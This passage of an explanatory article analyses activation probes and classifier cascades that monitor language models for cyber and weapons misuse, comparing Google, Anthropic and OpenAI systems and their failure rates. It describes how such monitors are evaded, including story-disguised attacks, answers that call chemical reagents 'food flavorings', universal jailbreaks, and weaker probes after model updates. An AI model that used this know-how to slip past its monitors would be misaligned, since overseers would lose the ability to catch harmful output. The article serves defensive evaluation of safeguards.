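where vⱼ = v·yⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight, proportional to e^(q·yⱼ). Suppose the weights are equal. A lone token scoring 6 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.3, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 3 give 3. MultiMax with one head would score the first case 6 and the second 3, which is the wrong order if the lone token is a fluke.

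#### Results

The first table shows the share of attacks that each method missed. Its last two rows are for language models that judged the prompts directly. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones used pooling similar to MultiMax.

| Method | Short attacks | Long attacks | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Narratives |
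|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
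| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The second table gives the false-positive rates at the same thresholds, and the published weighted error.

| Method | Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Security, short | Security, several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
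| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 2.21% |

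The rolling-window probe, which the team selected for further experiments, solved most of the long-input problem without training on long inputs. An attention probe trained on them worked slightly better overall but took 22 times the resources to train. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed many disguised attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story with the request built into it, and an automatic check confirmed that the resulting answers were still harmful. The probe missed 42.5% of these stories, about twice as many as Flash did. Replacing the probe's windows with MultiMax pooling at test time lowered this to 23.0%, but its overall error then varied much more between training runs.

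The published errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. For example, a weight of 2 gives Flash an error of (50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.76 + 2 × 57.54) / 114, or 2.04%, where 1.0, 33.76 and 57.54 are the sums of its false-positive rates on ordinary prompts, its false-positive rates on security questions, and its miss rates. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be 3.1% and the selected probe's 4.2%. The probe would still be about level with Pro, but further behind Flash.

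Small differences between the probes are weak evidence that one design is better than another. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. When they resampled those runs, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's only 51% of the time, though it always beat the linear probe. Some of the test sets also seem small. Every rate for harmless multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the difference between 3.3% and 11.5% is probably the difference between two conversations and seven.

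#### Adding a language model

The team's cascade uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- if the probe's score is at or below t₀, the prompt passes
- if it is at or above t₁, the system flags the prompt
- if it is in between, a language model decides

Deferring about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two results probably come from different settings, because sending 8% of cases to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them.

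The improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, and the team found the best settings by trying different thresholds on the test data. The saving is much clearer, since the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues do not say how many live requests those probes flag or what happens to the flagged requests.

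### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its probe has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe catches 80 harmful requests and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only one alarm in 126 is correct. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all by hand would take 336 hours.

A second classifier can do most of this checking. It processes only 10,079 requests, about 1% of the traffic, so the company can afford a large model, but it must be very precise. The table assumes that it catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, and shows how the outcome depends on the share of the probe's false alarms that it also flags.

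| False alarms also flagged | Harmful requests caught | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 72 | 1,410 | 5% |
| 0.72% | 72 | 72 | 50% |
| 0.3% | 72 | 30 | 71% |

The first and last rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short security questions and ordinary short prompts, respectively. A harmless request that triggers a cyber-misuse probe is more likely to resemble a security question, so the first rate may be closer to what a company would see. Testing the second classifier on random traffic would therefore make it look far better than it is in the cascade, so the developer should test it on the probe's false alarms.

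The second classifier also cannot recover the 20 harmful requests that the probe missed. To catch more, the developer can lower the probe's threshold. If the probe then flagged 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, the second classifier would process about 50,000 requests instead of 10,000, and the cascade would catch about 86 harmful requests instead of 72. If a model update lowers the probe's scores, as one Mistral release did, the probe passes fewer requests to the second classifier and the cascade catches fewer harmful ones.

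### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's system guards against jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers got around it by having the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues now classify each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A probe needs no extra step to do this, because the activations of the answer's tokens already reflect the prompt.

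The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If one exchange turns harmful halfway through and another with the same opening does not, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the scores of the last 16 tokens into a smoothed score z̄ₜ, and they weighted the training loss at each token by

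wₜ = e^z̄ₜ / Σᵤ e^z̄ᵤ

If the smoothed scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −4 and 2, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.2% and 99.5%, so the harmless opening hardly affects the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the same weights concentrate the loss on it. This suits a live monitor, because a single alarm is enough to stop an answer.

The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Anthropic's models, setting the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats. When the probe read every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did nearly as well as a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the guard model worked better than using either alone or combining two guard models, probably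 because the probe and the guard model shared fewer errors than two guard models did.

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares this system with its predecessors. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

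| System | Computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is strong evidence that the probe reduces the number of exchanges the second stage must check. In a month-long shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without acting on it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. These figures do not measure how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

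The evidence that the new system is also harder to jailbreak is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak but none that answered all eight questions in that much detail. But if the system were only as robust as the oldest one in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the single-exchange classifier, this would happen 48% of the time. The underlying models and some of the questions also changed between tests.

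Because the probe's score counts for 55% of the final score, drift in the probe affects refusals as well as escalations. If an update added 1 to every probe score, the final scores of escalated exchanges would rise by 0.55, and the system would refuse more of them even if the second classifier had not changed.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes two uses of probes, which the company calls activation classifiers. Both apply to Sol and Terra, the two most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

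In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the model's activations as the model writes. If the classifier predicts harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has finished, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm that the check catches therefore causes only a short delay.

The other use is a cascade that covers all conversations. Activation classifiers and older text classifiers screen for content related to biology or security, and anything that one of them flags goes to a language model trained to apply OpenAI's safety policy. This first stage screens for topics, whereas Anthropic's screens for harmful exchanges, so it probably flags many legitimate questions.

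On a set of difficult examples, the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These figures are hard to judge because OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with them, though it acknowledges that its safeguards for Sol create friction for legitimate users. It also gives no separate figures for the activation classifiers, so their contribution is unknown.

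The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different cybersecurity requests, in every round of testing before the release, often within hours. The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

### What companies say about model updates

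OpenAI is the only one of the three companies to address the problem directly in these documents. It says that activation patterns differ across models, so it trains and tunes its activation classifiers "separately for each model". This means a probe trained for Sol would not be reused on Terra, but the statement does not cover what happens to that probe when Sol itself changes.

Four weeks later, OpenAI introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions (*GPT-5.6 – August Updates*, 2026). The update changed how Sol handles sensitive requests. For example, its share of safe answers rose from 91.1% to 94.5% on a test of biology questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

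OpenAI says the new versions run with the safeguards "developed for the previous models". This could mean that the company applied July's activation classifiers unchanged to the August version of Sol, which would make them frozen probes, or that it kept the design and refitted the classifiers. OpenAI refers readers to the July system card for the performance of its monitors, but that card gives results only for the July models.

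The other two companies disclose less about updates. Anthropic's researchers tested probes on Sonnet 4 and built the production probe on Sonnet 4.5, so they evidently fitted a new probe for the new model. But the main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't describe checking a probe after a smaller update to the same model. Kramár and colleagues tested their main probes on many kinds of prompt, but not on a later version of Gemini.

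OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes preparations for the company's next model, comes closest to describing a recheck. OpenAI retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that its safeguards still stop them. This is a useful test of the whole system, but it could miss a weakened probe if it counts only the final outcome, because the model's own refusals also stop jailbreaks.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 such requests, the classifiers would have to stop 410 with Sol and 85 with Astra. If their recall on these requests fell from 80% with Sol to 60% with Astra, the number getting through would still drop from 82 to 34, and the system would look safer. Running the classifiers on all 1,000 requests, including those the model refuses, would reveal the lower recall.
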